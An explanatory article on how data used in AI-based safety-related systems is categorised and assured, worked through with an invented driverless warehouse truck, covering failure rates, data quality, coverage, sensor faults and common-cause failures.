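# The four categories of data in AI safety-related systems and how each is assured

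## The four categories of data and why their faults are systematic

A safety-related system is one whose failure can raise the risk of harm to people, such as the interlock on a machine guard, a railway's signalling or the controller of a driverless vehicle. When such a system contains artificial intelligence (AI), its safety depends on data as well as on hardware and program code. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body for engineers, sorts this data into four categories. Input data comes from the system's sensors during operation, training data shapes the AI model, test data is used to check the finished model, and experience data accumulates while the system is in service. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) identifies the quality and completeness of these data sets as a potentially significant source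 of systematic failures, which have a fixed cause and recur whenever the same conditions do.

### Safety functions and the warehouse truck

A safety-related system must perform one or more safety functions, which are actions that achieve or maintain a safe state, such as stopping a vehicle when a person is in its path. A dangerous failure leaves the system unable to perform its safety function. IEC 61508, the basic international standard in this field, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. For a function that the system must perform often or continuously, SIL 1 allows an average of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one per 100,000 hours. Each higher level lowers this limit by a factor of ten.

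In an invented example, a camera on a driverless warehouse truck feeds a model that detects people, and the truck must stop when the model detects a person in its path. The truck meets 10 people an hour. Its safety function is rated SIL 2, so its dangerous failure rate must stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. If every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the model must miss fewer than one person in ten million. A truck running day and night would need about 114 years to meet ten million people.

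On a real truck, the model would get only part of the 10⁻⁶ allowance, because the camera, computer and brakes would each use some of it. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of IEC 61508 that defines its terms, calls for a safety strategy that considers sensors, controlling devices and actuators together. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, explains in its product documentation that engineers add up the failure rates of all the components in the chain, and the total must not exceed the limit for the SIL. For simplicity, this example gives the truck's model the whole allowance.

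### Random and systematic failure

A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or breakdown. Engineers can't predict when a particular brake valve will stick, but they can estimate how often this happens from records of thousands of valves. A systematic failure is caused by a specification, design, procedure or data set. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety from the International Labour Organization, lists several triggers of systematic faults, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, and incorrect or incomplete inputs from sensors. The entry is about control systems in general, but it also fairly describes how a trained model goes wrong.

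The remedies differ too. A mechanic can replace a worn valve, but replacing a camera with an identical one does not fix a model that cannot recognise a kneeling person. Somebody has to find the cause and remove it. A SIL is therefore more than a number, and the IET describes it as a mapping between levels of risk and engineering judgement about which methods to apply. In the same publication, the IET acknowledges that the methods in existing standards do not comprehensively address the errors of AI components.

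A systematic failure can still have a rate. Its cause is fixed, but the conditions that trigger it occur irregularly, and the rate depends on how often they occur. Suppose the truck's model misses everybody who wears dark clothes and no high-visibility vest, and that one in every 10,000 people the truck meets is dressed this way. The dangerous failure rate is then 10 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻³ per hour, a thousand times the limit, even though the model detects 9,999 of every 10,000 people. The rate also depends on the warehouse as well as the truck. If the warehouse starts to admit more visitors in dark coats, the rate goes up even if the truck stays the same.

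### Data in place of a specification

A gap like the one about dark clothes usually starts in the training data, and the reason lies in how a model learns.

Programmers of conventional software start from a written specification, and an auditor can follow a line from each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can write such a specification for what a person looks like from every angle and in every light. Developers collect images instead, and people attach a label to each one, such as "person here" or "no person". The model itself is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions of them. The training program feeds an image to the model, compares the output with the label, computes an error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It does this many times over the whole set. In effect it searches for parameters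 that make one quantity small:

average error = (error on sample 1 + error on sample 2 + … + error on sample *n*) ÷ *n*

The formula has no term for danger. If no sample contains a condition, errors in that condition add nothing to the sum, so training does not penalize them. A condition that appears in 10 of 100,000 samples carries one ten-thousandth of the weight, however deadly it is in the warehouse, unless the developers weight it more heavily.

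The formula also does not determine which features of an image the model will rely on. The IET recounts what it calls an anecdote about a model that was meant to identify images of fish but sorted them by the fingers holding the fish. If everyone in the truck's training images wears an orange vest, the model can reduce its error just as well by using the colour orange as by using the shape of a human body.

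So the data partly serves as the specification would in conventional software, and a missing image resembles a missing requirement but is harder to find. Written requirements also have gaps. The IET's example is the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which looks complete until the signal breaks down or a police officer waves the traffic through. A reviewer can at least read that rule and object to it, but nobody can read a million parameters and notice that the training images included no dark coats. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, similarly says that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and that their decision-making is opaque, which together make hazard analysis very difficult.

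The requirement that the truck must stop for people comes from an analysis of the hazards, and engineers should set it before they collect any images. It should then determine which data they collect. The IET advises engineers against working backwards from the data they already have, even though this is tempting when data is scarce and expensive.

### The four categories and the four concerns

The division first appeared in the IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a short paper of 2022, which described data as "loosely divided" into input, training, test and experience. The publication of 2024 kept the four names and defined them:

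- Input data is data that the sensor elements of the safety-related system produce and that the AI model uses to make decisions.
- Training data consists of specific data sets that teach the model to make correct decisions.
- Test data is a data set specifically for testing, verifying and validating the model. Verification asks whether the engineers built the system right, and validation asks whether they built the right system.
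- Experience data is data from the operational phase.

These definitions use different criteria. Training data and test data are defined by their use, and input data by both its use and its source, the sensors. Experience data is defined only by when it is collected, so anything the operator collects in service qualifies, whatever its purpose. Most of the awkward cases discussed later come from these differences.

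The 2024 publication then sets out four concerns for anyone who wants to keep systematic errors out of the data.

Independence is about the relation between training data and test data. A model can fit its training samples closely and still fail on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. Developers will have trouble detecting this fault if the test samples are too similar to the training samples. The IET suggests using separate teams for development and testing as one way to strengthen independence.

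Reliability concerns input data. The sensors must deliver data with an integrity that matches the risk. The IET sees no need for new methods here, since engineers can already design a sensor subsystem under IEC 61508.

Bias arises when the training or test data is not diverse or representative enough, or does not cover the whole problem. The model may then give the wrong weight to some factor, or leave out one that it needs for rare but foreseeable conditions. Bias has a wider meaning here than in debates about fairness, although the two can overlap. One of the IET's examples is a model that may fail to identify people of other ethnicities because its training data included people of only one. On a truck, this failure would be unfair and could also kill someone.

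Drift is a change in the input data over time, caused by changing seasons or a degrading sensor, for example. Engineers can build in corrections for the drift they foresee. Somebody must monitor the data in service to detect any other drift. If it occurs, the system needs retraining, new tests and an updated assurance case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use) before it returns to service.

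The IET's list was different in its 2022 paper, where it asked for data that was independent, reliable, diverse and comprehensive. Diversity and comprehensiveness later became part of the concern about bias, and drift, which the 2022 paper mentioned only under maintenance, became a separate concern. Neither list has a separate entry for wrong labels, which is odd given how directly they corrupt training. The 2024 publication covers them elsewhere, as human error in preparing the data.

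The definitions also leave open who owns the data. In practice, ownership tends to be spread over several organisations, so a fault in one company's data can defeat another company's checks.

| Category | Role | Usual owner | Typical fault on the truck | IET concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Feeds the model's decisions in operation | Truck manufacturer; warehouse operator for upkeep | Dust on the lens hides a person | Reliability, drift |
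| Training data | Sets the model's parameters | Model developer | Everybody in the images wears an orange vest | Bias, independence from test data |
| Test data | Checks the finished model | Test team, ideally separate from the developers | The images come from the same recordings as the training images | Independence from training data, bias |
| Experience data | Records how the system performs in service | Warehouse operator and truck manufacturer | The log records only stops, so a missed person leaves no trace | Drift |

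### From a data fault to a hazard

The IET connects AI faults with accidents through a simplified chain, drawn from work by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, in which a machine learning failure leads to a software failure, then a system failure, then a hazard. On the truck, the chain starts with the data fault and runs as follows.

1. The developers record their training images during two weeks in which site rules oblige everybody to wear an orange vest. This is the data fault.
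2. Months later a visitor in a dark coat steps into the aisle. The model computes a score of 0.2 for "person", and the threshold for a detection is 0.5. This is the model error.
3. The perception software reports a clear path to the truck's controller. The fault has now become a software failure.
4. The controller sends no command to the brakes, and the truck does not stop. The safety function has failed, and with it the system.
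5. The truck is moving towards a person, which is the hazard. Whether harm follows depends on the speed of the truck and on whether the visitor jumps aside.

Nothing in this sequence is broken. The lens is clean, the controller works as designed, and the brakes would have worked, so diagnostics that look for defective hardware will find no fault. Taking twenty images during the approach instead of one doesn't help much, because they all show the same coat and are nearly identical.

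If the test images come from the same two weeks, they contain no dark coats either, and the model passes. The test data hides the miss but does not cause it. A log that records only stops has the same effect, because the visitor who jumps aside leaves no entry and the operator goes on believing that the truck has a perfect record. Faults in training data and input data can cause wrong decisions, which then go undetected because of faults in test data and experience data.

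Input data is the only category whose faults can also be random. A camera cable can work loose on a single truck at an unpredictable time, but if the manufacturer mounts the camera too high on every truck, the fault is systematic. The IET mentions both kinds of failure in sensor subsystems. A recorded data set does not wear out. A gap in the training images is there from the first day and stays until somebody fills it.

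### Why a second copy gives no protection

The manufacturer installs the same parameters on every truck it sells. A worn brake endangers the people around one truck, but the gap in the training images travels with the whole fleet. With 100 trucks, each missing people at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, somebody somewhere steps in front of a truck that will not stop every ten hours on average. (The copying has one benefit: a corrected model repairs every truck at once.)

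Engineers usually guard against hardware failure with redundancy, where a second component takes over when the first one fails, but this doesn't help when both components have the same fault. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 10,000, at random and independently of each other. Both will miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters. At 10 encounters an hour, that is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, ten times better than the truck needs. But if both detectors are copies of the truck's model working on the same image, whenever one misses the dark coat, the other misses it too. The rate stays at 10⁻³ per hour, and the second computer protects only against the breakdown of the first. Adding a second camera a metre to the side would probably help little, because the image would change only slightly and the coat would still be dark.

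Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a layer of protection as independent only if its designers can demonstrate that it has no potential for common cause failures with any other layer they claim. IEC 61508 does allow two elements with the same systematic capability (a grade for how well an element resists systematic faults) to earn the next grade up together, but only once and only if they are sufficiently independent, according to documentation from the microcontroller manufacturer Microchip. One way to achieve that independence is functional diversity, which means doing the job in two different ways.

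Two copies of a model fail this test. Two networks of different design trained on the same images probably fail it as well, because those images included no dark coats. A laser scanner that stops the truck for any object, whether a person or a pallet, is much more likely to pass. The IET expects many AI systems to need a protective layer of this kind, built on fixed rules. The truck in this example has none, so its model alone must perform the safety function.

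### Other ways to divide the data

The IET's 2024 claim that data in AI systems is "normally divided" into its four categories is too strong, because others divide it differently and so does the IET itself. The machine learning chapter of the same publication lists training data, testing data and "verification data". It also allows developers to fine-tune the model using results on the testing data, which would undo the independence called for in the chapter on data.

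The Digital Transformation Agency's *Data*, part of a standard for AI in the Australian government, divides data by phase. Development data comprises training, validation and test sets. Deployment data comprises live inputs, user inputs and configuration data, together with the system's outputs, logs and health data. The scheme covers more kinds of data than the IET's does, but it puts the camera image that determines whether the truck brakes under the same heading as the log an engineer reads a month later. These are very different for a safety argument, because the image has to be right within a fraction of a second and the log has to be complete.

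The Open Data Institute's *A taxonomy of the data involved in developing, using and monitoring AI* (2024) has three phases, the third of which is monitoring, and divides them into many more types of data, from fine-tuning data to prompts. The institute designed it for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but would like people to apply it to narrower models too. The monitoring phase includes data about a model's usage and performance in context, which is close to the IET's experience data.

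Set beside these schemes, the IET's division shows a few gaps.

Validation data is the most obvious omission. Developers use it to compare candidate models and tune their settings, and Adelard notes that they often sample it from the training data. It is unrelated to validation in the safety engineer's sense, and the IET's name for it, "verification data", is also confusing. Because it influences which model developers choose, it belongs with the training data rather than the test data, and a good score on it is no substitute for a test.

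Configuration data, such as the truck's detection threshold of 0.5, does not come from a sensor, and no model learns from it. If a technician loads another vehicle's file, with a threshold of 0.9, the truck will drive at people whom its model scored at 0.8. The IET warns about this kind of mistake under maintenance, but none of the four categories covers configuration data.

Retrieved documents are texts that some AI systems look up before they answer. The truck uses none, but an assistant that advises maintenance staff might search the repair manuals first. The Digital Transformation Agency allows such collections to count as training data. The Open Data Institute places them under deployment, but acknowledges that the technique makes it difficult to separate development and deployment strictly. They function most like input data, because the model uses them to make a decision without changing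 its parameters. An outdated manual should therefore be treated as a possible source of faulty input, as a dirty lens would be.

Simulated data differs from real data in its origin, so it can belong to several categories. For example, a developer can train or test a system on computer-generated images of people in dark coats. The IET cautions that such data can only be as representative as the simulation that produced it.

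These cases are easier to place if the categories are treated as roles that data plays rather than kinds of data. Ten seconds of video from the truck's camera is input data while the truck uses it to determine whether to brake, and becomes experience data once the operator stores it. If the developers later label the recording, it can become training data or test data for the next version of the model, but it should not be both for the same version.

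The roles stay separate only while the model stays fixed in service. Some systems keep learning in service, so each input immediately becomes training data as well, and any test result describes an earlier version of the model. The IET considers such learning inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, which require a fresh assessment before a changed system returns to service. Adelard judges that assuring it is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The truck's model therefore learns only in the developer's workshop.

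## What quality and completeness mean for a data set

Because the truck's model learns only in the workshop, its developers must have the right images before they train each version. "Quality" is too vague a standard for judging whether they do. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to gather evidence that a machine learning component is safe enough for its use, splits it into four properties: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. A data set should have all four, and having any three does not guarantee the fourth.

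### The four properties

Relevance is how well the data match the behaviour that engineers want in the operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a data set of German road signs, which is not relevant to a system for British roads. Suppose a supplier offers the truck's developers 100,000 warehouse images taken with ceiling cameras. Half the images contain a person, the people appear in every light, posture and kind of clothing, and every label is right. The images are still not relevant to the truck, because its camera sits half a metre above the floor, and from that height a person close by appears mostly as a pair of legs.

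Completeness depends on how the samples are spread across the domain, including which features occur together. Suppose the developers now record with the truck's own camera, again with people in half the images and with correct labels. All the people stand in the loading bay, and all the images without people show the aisles. The model can get every image right by recognising the bay door. The survey describes a similar case where the type of animal in an image correlates with the background. Checking one condition at a time won't reveal the problem, since the set contains both places and plenty of people.

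Balance is the proportion of each kind of sample in a data set. A set can contain every condition and combination, with correct labels, and still be unbalanced. If 99,000 of its 100,000 images show nobody, a model that always answers "no person" is right 99% of the time. Developers can add samples of the scarce class or remove some of the common one. They can also give the scarce samples more weight in training, though Ashmore and colleagues warn that this can be ineffective for deep networks trained over many passes through the data. Real warehouse aisles are empty most of the time, so a failure rate measured on a balanced set needs correcting before it applies to the warehouse.

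Accuracy covers measurement errors and similar faults, such as imprecise sensors, wrong labels and faulty software. Suppose a bug in the recording program stores each label with the next image. Whenever somebody steps into view, the first image that shows them is labelled "no person". The images are still relevant, complete and balanced, but the labels are wrong when they matter most. In other cases the right label isn't obvious, and the survey gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist.

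The properties overlap more than they appear to in these examples. The ceiling images are also incomplete once camera height is on the list of conditions. But a check for one property can miss the lack of another. Counting the images in each class takes seconds and reveals an imbalance, but the loading bay images would pass that check. The IET's concern about bias covers relevance, completeness and balance together, so it is easy to check one and assume the rest.

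### The four spaces of inputs

Completeness also needs a reference, because a set can be complete for one range of inputs and not for another. Ashmore and colleagues define four such ranges, which they call spaces:

- The input space, I, contains every input that the software can accept.
- The operational space, O, is the part of I that engineers can expect the model to receive in the intended operating domain.
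- The failure space, F, is the part of I that the model may receive when something else in the system has failed.
- The adversarial space, A, is the part of I that the model may receive during an attack.

A fly on the camera lens belongs to O because it comes from the environment, while a cracked lens belongs to F because it is a state of the system. The resulting images may look much alike, but engineers find the two problems in different ways. They find the crack by checking the system's architecture for failures that could affect the model's input, and they find the fly by studying the warehouse. The architecture can also keep some of F from reaching the model, for example by withholding images from a camera that fails its self-test.

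O covers more than the site rules allow. Even if a rule requires everybody to wear an orange vest, O still includes dark coats, because engineers can expect some visitors to break the rule.

The spaces help determine what each of the four data categories should contain. Training data should mainly cover O, but it also needs samples from F and A wherever developers want a particular response. Ashmore and colleagues note that training on adversarial inputs with correct labels can reduce misclassification. Real failures are often expensive or dangerous to record, so developers will probably have to generate many samples from F.

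Test data should cover O, F and A, with separate scores for each. Otherwise, a few hundred images taken through a cracked lens would distort a miss rate meant to describe ordinary conditions.

Input data may come from O, F or A, and the engineers have to make the system detect inputs that fall outside O. Experience data is a sample of O as it really is at one site, together with any failures that happened there, and it may contain no attacks. It is particularly valuable because developers can learn from it that O is larger than they assumed.

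### Coverage by condition

No data set can be complete over I. In the survey's example, an input is a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, each with 8 bits. That makes 524,288 bits, so there are 2^524,288 possible images, a number with 157,827 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static. O is a tiny part of I, but it still contains far too many images to collect, and nobody can define its boundary exactly.

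Engineers can count conditions instead of images. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, or of combinations of conditions, that a data set contains. Suppose the truck's engineers list ten conditions: light, clothing, posture, distance, the direction the person faces, how much of the body a rack hides, what the person carries, the background, glare from the floor, and the speed of the truck. They divide each one into five levels, so that light, for example, runs from direct sun to emergency lighting. The number of full combinations is

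5^10 = 9,765,625.

That is far more than most developers could record and label, but the safety target is just as demanding. If all the combinations were equally common and the model failed on one of them, the truck would miss a person 10 ÷ 9,765,625 ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is slightly over its limit of 10⁻⁶. In a real warehouse, some combinations are common and others never occur, so the engineers can remove many from the list, but they can't remove one just because it is rare.

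Pairwise coverage is a much cheaper target. It requires every pair of levels from two different conditions to appear together in at least one image. Ten conditions form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs of conditions, and each of these has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, which gives

45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs.

Every image shows 45 of them at once, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all.

Pairwise coverage does not account for faults that occur only when three conditions coincide. Ten conditions form 120 groups of three, each with 125 combinations of levels, which gives 15,000 combinations in total. One image shows 120 of these, so a set of 40 images that covers every pair covers at most 4,800 of them, less than a third. A set with 100% pairwise coverage might contain dark coats in dim light, kneeling people in dark coats and kneeling people in dim light, but nobody who kneels in a dark coat in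 dim light. Suppose that each of these three conditions holds independently in one encounter out of 50. All three then coincide in one encounter out of 125,000. If the model misses the person every time this happens, it fails 8 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is eighty times the limit.

The engineers could require coverage of triples or groups of four, but each step up would take more data. Even then, coverage only describes the data, so the model can still fail on a combination that its training images included.

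A more serious weakness is that coverage depends on the list of conditions. Suppose the cold store has a curtain of plastic strips across its entrance, which blurs anyone standing behind it, and nobody thought to list it. The omission doesn't lower the score, which is calculated only from the listed conditions. If the engineers later add an eleventh condition for what the camera looks through, again with five levels, the number of pairs rises to 1,375. The existing images were all taken through clear air, so they cover only 1,175 of these. Pairwise coverage drops from 100% to 85%, although the images haven't changed.

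Some checks start from the data instead. Ashmore and colleagues recommend plotting how the samples spread along each feature, comparing the densest regions with the sparsest, and searching for large empty regions. On a plot of distance against light, for example, the truck's developers might find no images beyond six metres in the dimmest aisles. If an input in service falls in the middle of that gap, the system should recognise that the model has no training data there. But these checks only find gaps in features that somebody has measured, so a plot of distance against light will not reveal the curtain. In 2019 the survey classed measuring completeness over O as an open challenge.

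Ashmore and colleagues also advise developers to talk to experts from the operating domain. This may well be the better way to find the curtain, because anyone who has driven a forklift through it would probably mention it early on.

### Guidewords and assurance levels

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, sets out a structured way to hold such conversations in its *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, 2026). The guidance treats data as something to analyse for hazards in its own right, alongside hardware and software. It applies to data in any safety-related system, with or without AI.

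The engineers first list the system's data artefacts, which are the items or collections of data it generates, processes or consumes. They then work out which properties each artefact must have for the system to operate safely. The guidance gives 24 properties, including integrity, timeliness and traceability. The hazard is typically the loss of one of these properties.

An accident described in the previous edition (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2025) shows why one property is not enough. In 2012 the commander of a Boeing 737 at Chambéry in France forgot to enter the aircraft's take-off weight in a flight computer. The software used the weight from the previous flight, so the calculated speed was too low and the tail hit the runway. A check for empty fields would have missed the error, because the field contained a weight. The club files the incident under timeliness and two related properties,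 suppression and lifetime, which concern data that should no longer be used.

To find such losses in advance, a team of people from different disciplines holds a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They combine each property with a set of guidewords, such as "partial loss" or "too late", and ask what would happen to the system. The 2025 edition lists guidewords for every property, and the club describes the process in version 4.0 as substantially the same. On the truck, three of the combinations might turn up the following:

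- *Partial loss* of completeness in the training data. A script that prepares the images deletes any that are too dark to label. The people in dim aisles disappear from the set, and the model later misses people there.
- *Loss* of timeliness in the input data. A buffer delays each image by half a second. At two metres per second, the truck travels another metre before it can react, even though nothing is wrong with the image itself.
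- *Too much* experience data. (The club calls the property "Goldilocks", meaning that the amount of data is just right.) A hundred trucks meet 24,000 people a day between them. If each truck saves ten seconds of video per encounter, somebody would have to watch 67 hours of video every day to find the people whom the trucks missed.

Guidewords help a team think of failure modes, but they don't ensure that the team finds them all. The club reports that a team using these guidewords in a 2020 HAZOP overlooked several. The team had considered how the system would detect and reject bad data, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. The truck could have the same problem. A check that discards dusty images is sensible, but somebody has to decide what the truck does after a minute without usable ones.

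Version 4.0 also requires anyone who claims conformance to consider how missing, hidden and obscured data affects safety. This is sensible, but it depends on people thinking of what might be missing.

The team then gives each risk a data safety assurance level (DSAL), from 0 to 4, by combining severity with likelihood. A single death counts as "major", the second most severe of five grades. In the 2025 edition, likelihood depends on how directly an error leads to an accident, how much the system depends on the data, and how easily people or other systems can prevent, detect or correct the error. The truck depends completely on its model, and a gap in the training images can lead directly to a collision. If nothing else can catch the error, the likelihood is high and the risk is DSAL 4. An independent laser scanner would reduce the dependence to medium and the risk to DSAL 3.

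One rule in this scheme is open to abuse, because the characteristic with the lowest likelihood determines the level and a single optimistic answer is enough to lower it. The club admits that this rule may seem counterintuitive, and says nobody may claim credit for a safeguard that isn't in place. But the likelihood for detection drops to medium if "some other people / systems" are involved in checking the data. The truck's test team could meet that description even if its test images came from the same two weeks as the training images. The developers should have to show that the check could find the error in question.

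The DSAL is a measure of rigour, not probability. At levels 3 and 4, the 2025 edition highly recommends that developers record why they trust the source of the data and how they derived the test data, among other measures. Such records would help an assessor discover that both sets of images came from the same two weeks, but they would not show that the model misses fewer than one person in ten million.

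### Data quality measures

ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, includes a part on measures, which are formulas that turn a property of the data set into a number. Neither guidewords nor assurance levels provide such a number. One simple measure is the share of samples that have a label. If 800 of the truck's 100,000 images lack a label, the share is 99.2%. The developers can write a minimum into the contract with a supplier, check every delivery automatically and compare successive versions of the data.

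Another part of the series describes the process for managing data quality. According to its scope statement, published by the British standards body BSI, it applies to training and evaluation data, including the labelling of training data, in organisations of any type or size. It therefore covers two of the IET's four categories. It would presumably also cover recordings from service once the developers use them for training or evaluation. The guidance is too general to list the conditions for a particular warehouse, so the engineers still have to write that list.

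The choice of properties matters as much as the formulas. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) also lists 24 characteristics, but only seven of their names appear on the Safety-Critical Systems Club's list. Balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness appear only on the Japanese list. The club's list includes fidelity, which is how well data maps to the real-world thing it models, but a photograph can be faithful to a worker in an orange vest whatever else the data set lacks. The truck's training images could therefore have intact files, correct labels and a full audit trail, and still show nobody in a dark coat. A team that works from the club's list should add the four properties found only on the Japanese list.

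Representativeness is harder to measure than the share of labelled images, because it requires comparing the data set with the warehouse. AISI Japan refers to a Japanese guideline on machine learning quality that has separate entries for "sufficiency of data design" and "coverage of dataset". For the truck, a program can calculate the coverage once the engineers have written their list and tagged the images. People who know the warehouse must judge whether the list is sufficient, for example whether it includes the plastic curtain.

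## Input data from sensors

The truck's model can still fail on a bad image in the aisle, even if it was trained on good ones. The camera takes ten images a second, and each passes through several hardware and software components before the model uses it. Most of these components can spoil an image without reporting an error.

### From the scene to the model

Light reflected from an orange vest eight metres ahead of the truck must pass through the air and the lens before it reaches the sensor. Dust, condensation or glare there can hide the person wearing the vest, even when all the electronics work.

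Each pixel in the image sensor collects light for a few thousandths of a second and turns it into an electric charge. A dim aisle yields little charge, so random variation, or noise, makes up more of the signal. The camera can also lose its calibration. The truck's software converts a position in the image into a position on the floor, assuming that the camera points straight ahead. If a pallet knocks the camera three degrees to one side, the software misplaces a person eight metres away by 8 × tan 3° ≈ 0.42 metres. The truck may then drive on even though the model has detected the person, because the calculated position lies beside its path.

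The camera then converts each charge into a whole number from 0 to 255. Anything brighter than the top of the scale also becomes 255. When low sun shines into the lens, the vest, the floor and the door behind them may all become 255, and no later processing can recover the differences between them.

Next the image travels over a cable to the computer. Some images may be lost and others may arrive late. Worse, a fault in the camera's memory can make it send the same image repeatedly. A frozen image of an empty aisle is still sharp and well lit, but it is out of date. After one second, a truck moving at two metres per second is two metres further on than the image shows. On a truck that combined the camera with a laser scanner, the two sensors' clocks would also have to be synchronised. If the readings were 100 milliseconds apart, the truck would have moved 20 centimetres between them, and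 a person crossing the aisle at walking pace would have moved about 15 centimetres.

Finally, a preprocessing program crops the image, shrinks it and rescales its numbers. It must do exactly what the corresponding program did in training, and small differences are easy to overlook. For example, each pixel has a number for red, one for green and one for blue, but some software libraries store them in the reverse order. If the training program used one order and the truck uses the other, an orange pixel (255, 128, 0) turns bright blue (0, 128, 255), and a model that learned to rely on orange vests receives images in which the vests are blue. The swap affects every truck in the fleet, and the camera's recordings look normal because it happens after they are made. The manufacturer can easily catch this fault by running a few stored reference images through the truck's software and comparing the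 resulting numbers with those from the training program.

### Self-tests and voting

Conventional functional safety has good methods for dealing with component failures in the sensor input path, and engineers usually begin with the sensor's failure rate.

Say the truck's camera fails dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 50,000 hours. Self-tests can detect many of these failures. A counter in each image exposes frozen and missing images, and a time stamp exposes late ones. A watchdog is a timer that stops the truck unless the software keeps resetting it, so it catches a program that has hung. A failure that a self-test detects is almost harmless, since the truck can stop, although it then stands idle until somebody repairs it. If the tests detect 90% of the dangerous failures, the rate of undetected ones is

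(1 − 0.9) × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

That is still twice the limit for the whole safety function, so the manufacturer adds a second, identical camera. The manufacturer must then choose a voting rule, which sets how many cameras must report a person before the truck stops.

Under a "one out of two" rule, a detection by either camera is enough to trigger a stop. The function fails only if both cameras fail, but a false detection by either one causes a needless stop. Under a "two out of two" rule, both cameras must detect something, which prevents many needless stops. However, the function fails if either camera fails, so its dangerous failure rate is double that of a single camera.

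"Two out of three" is the usual compromise, because one faulty camera can neither prevent a stop nor cause one. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) reproduces the standard's formulas for this arrangement and for one out of two. The term for independent double failures is three times as large for two out of three, because three cameras form three pairs and the failure of any pair is enough to prevent a stop. The terms for failures with a shared cause are the same for both arrangements, so the third camera gives no extra protection against those failures.

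### Two cameras and a common-cause factor

Engineers account for shared causes of failure with β, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its partner. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the usual model, which splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ.

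Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One*, an article from a chip manufacturer, examines the standard's hourly formula for a one-out-of-two pair. With its simplifications, such as repairs that take no time, the formula reduces to

failure rate of the pair = (1 − β)² × λ² × *T* + β × λ.

λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in one camera, and *T* is the time between inspections thorough enough to find them. The first term covers one camera failing unnoticed and the other failing independently before the next inspection. The second term covers failures that disable both cameras at once.

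Each of the truck's two cameras has a failure rate (λ) of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The following results for the pair assume an inspection every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous running.

| β | Independent failures per hour | Common-cause failures per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
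| 15% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

All four totals are below 10⁻⁶, so adding the second camera is sufficient as far as hardware is concerned. But the totals depend heavily on β. When β is 10%, the total is almost six times what it would be for fully independent cameras, and more frequent inspections would barely help because they reduce only the first term. Analog Devices points out that no amount of inspection can bring the total below βλ.

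IEC 61508 offers a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β. Govardhan Rao and colleagues say it is unclear how the standard chose the score for each question, and they propose 33 more questions. Several from the combined list would suit the truck, such as whether the redundant sensors are far enough apart and whether different people maintain them at different times. Otherwise, one technician could clean both lenses with the wrong solvent on the same afternoon, creating a common cause of failure.

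Field evidence suggests that engineers tend to choose too low a β. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and common-cause ones. Among gas detectors, fire detectors and process transmitters, they counted 251 dangerous failures that automatic tests had not detected, 71 of which belonged to common-cause events. They suggested a β of 15% for all three groups, compared with 6% or 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. The 2% that Analog Devices takes from a machinery safety standard looks optimistic by comparison. Offshore gas detectors differ from warehouse cameras, and the numbers varied a lot between installations, some of which had no common-cause failures in certain groups. Even so, a manufacturer that claims 2% for two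 identical cameras on the same bracket should have to justify that figure.

### What the sum leaves out

The warehouse has a west-facing loading door. On clear evenings, the sun shines almost horizontally through it into both camera lenses of a truck heading for the door. Both cameras are working to specification, but the sun is brighter than the range the specification covers, so they send white images and the model detects no people in either.

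If one encounter in 5,000 happens in this glare, the truck fails to stop 10 ÷ 5,000 = 2 × 10⁻³ times per hour, about 8,600 times the total in the table for a β of 10%. Even a β of 100%, which treats the two cameras as one, would not have revealed the problem, because the formula would give only 2 × 10⁻⁶. β is a fraction of the failures in λ, and λ excludes glare because no camera has failed.

Analog Devices acknowledges that the formula has no term for systematic faults, whose contribution engineers generally consider unquantifiable. However, Hauge and colleagues included failures that originated in design as well as in operation, so a β estimated from field data captures some systematic causes. But their data came from maintenance notifications, which nobody files for temporary failures such as a camera that fails in sunlight and works again after sunset.

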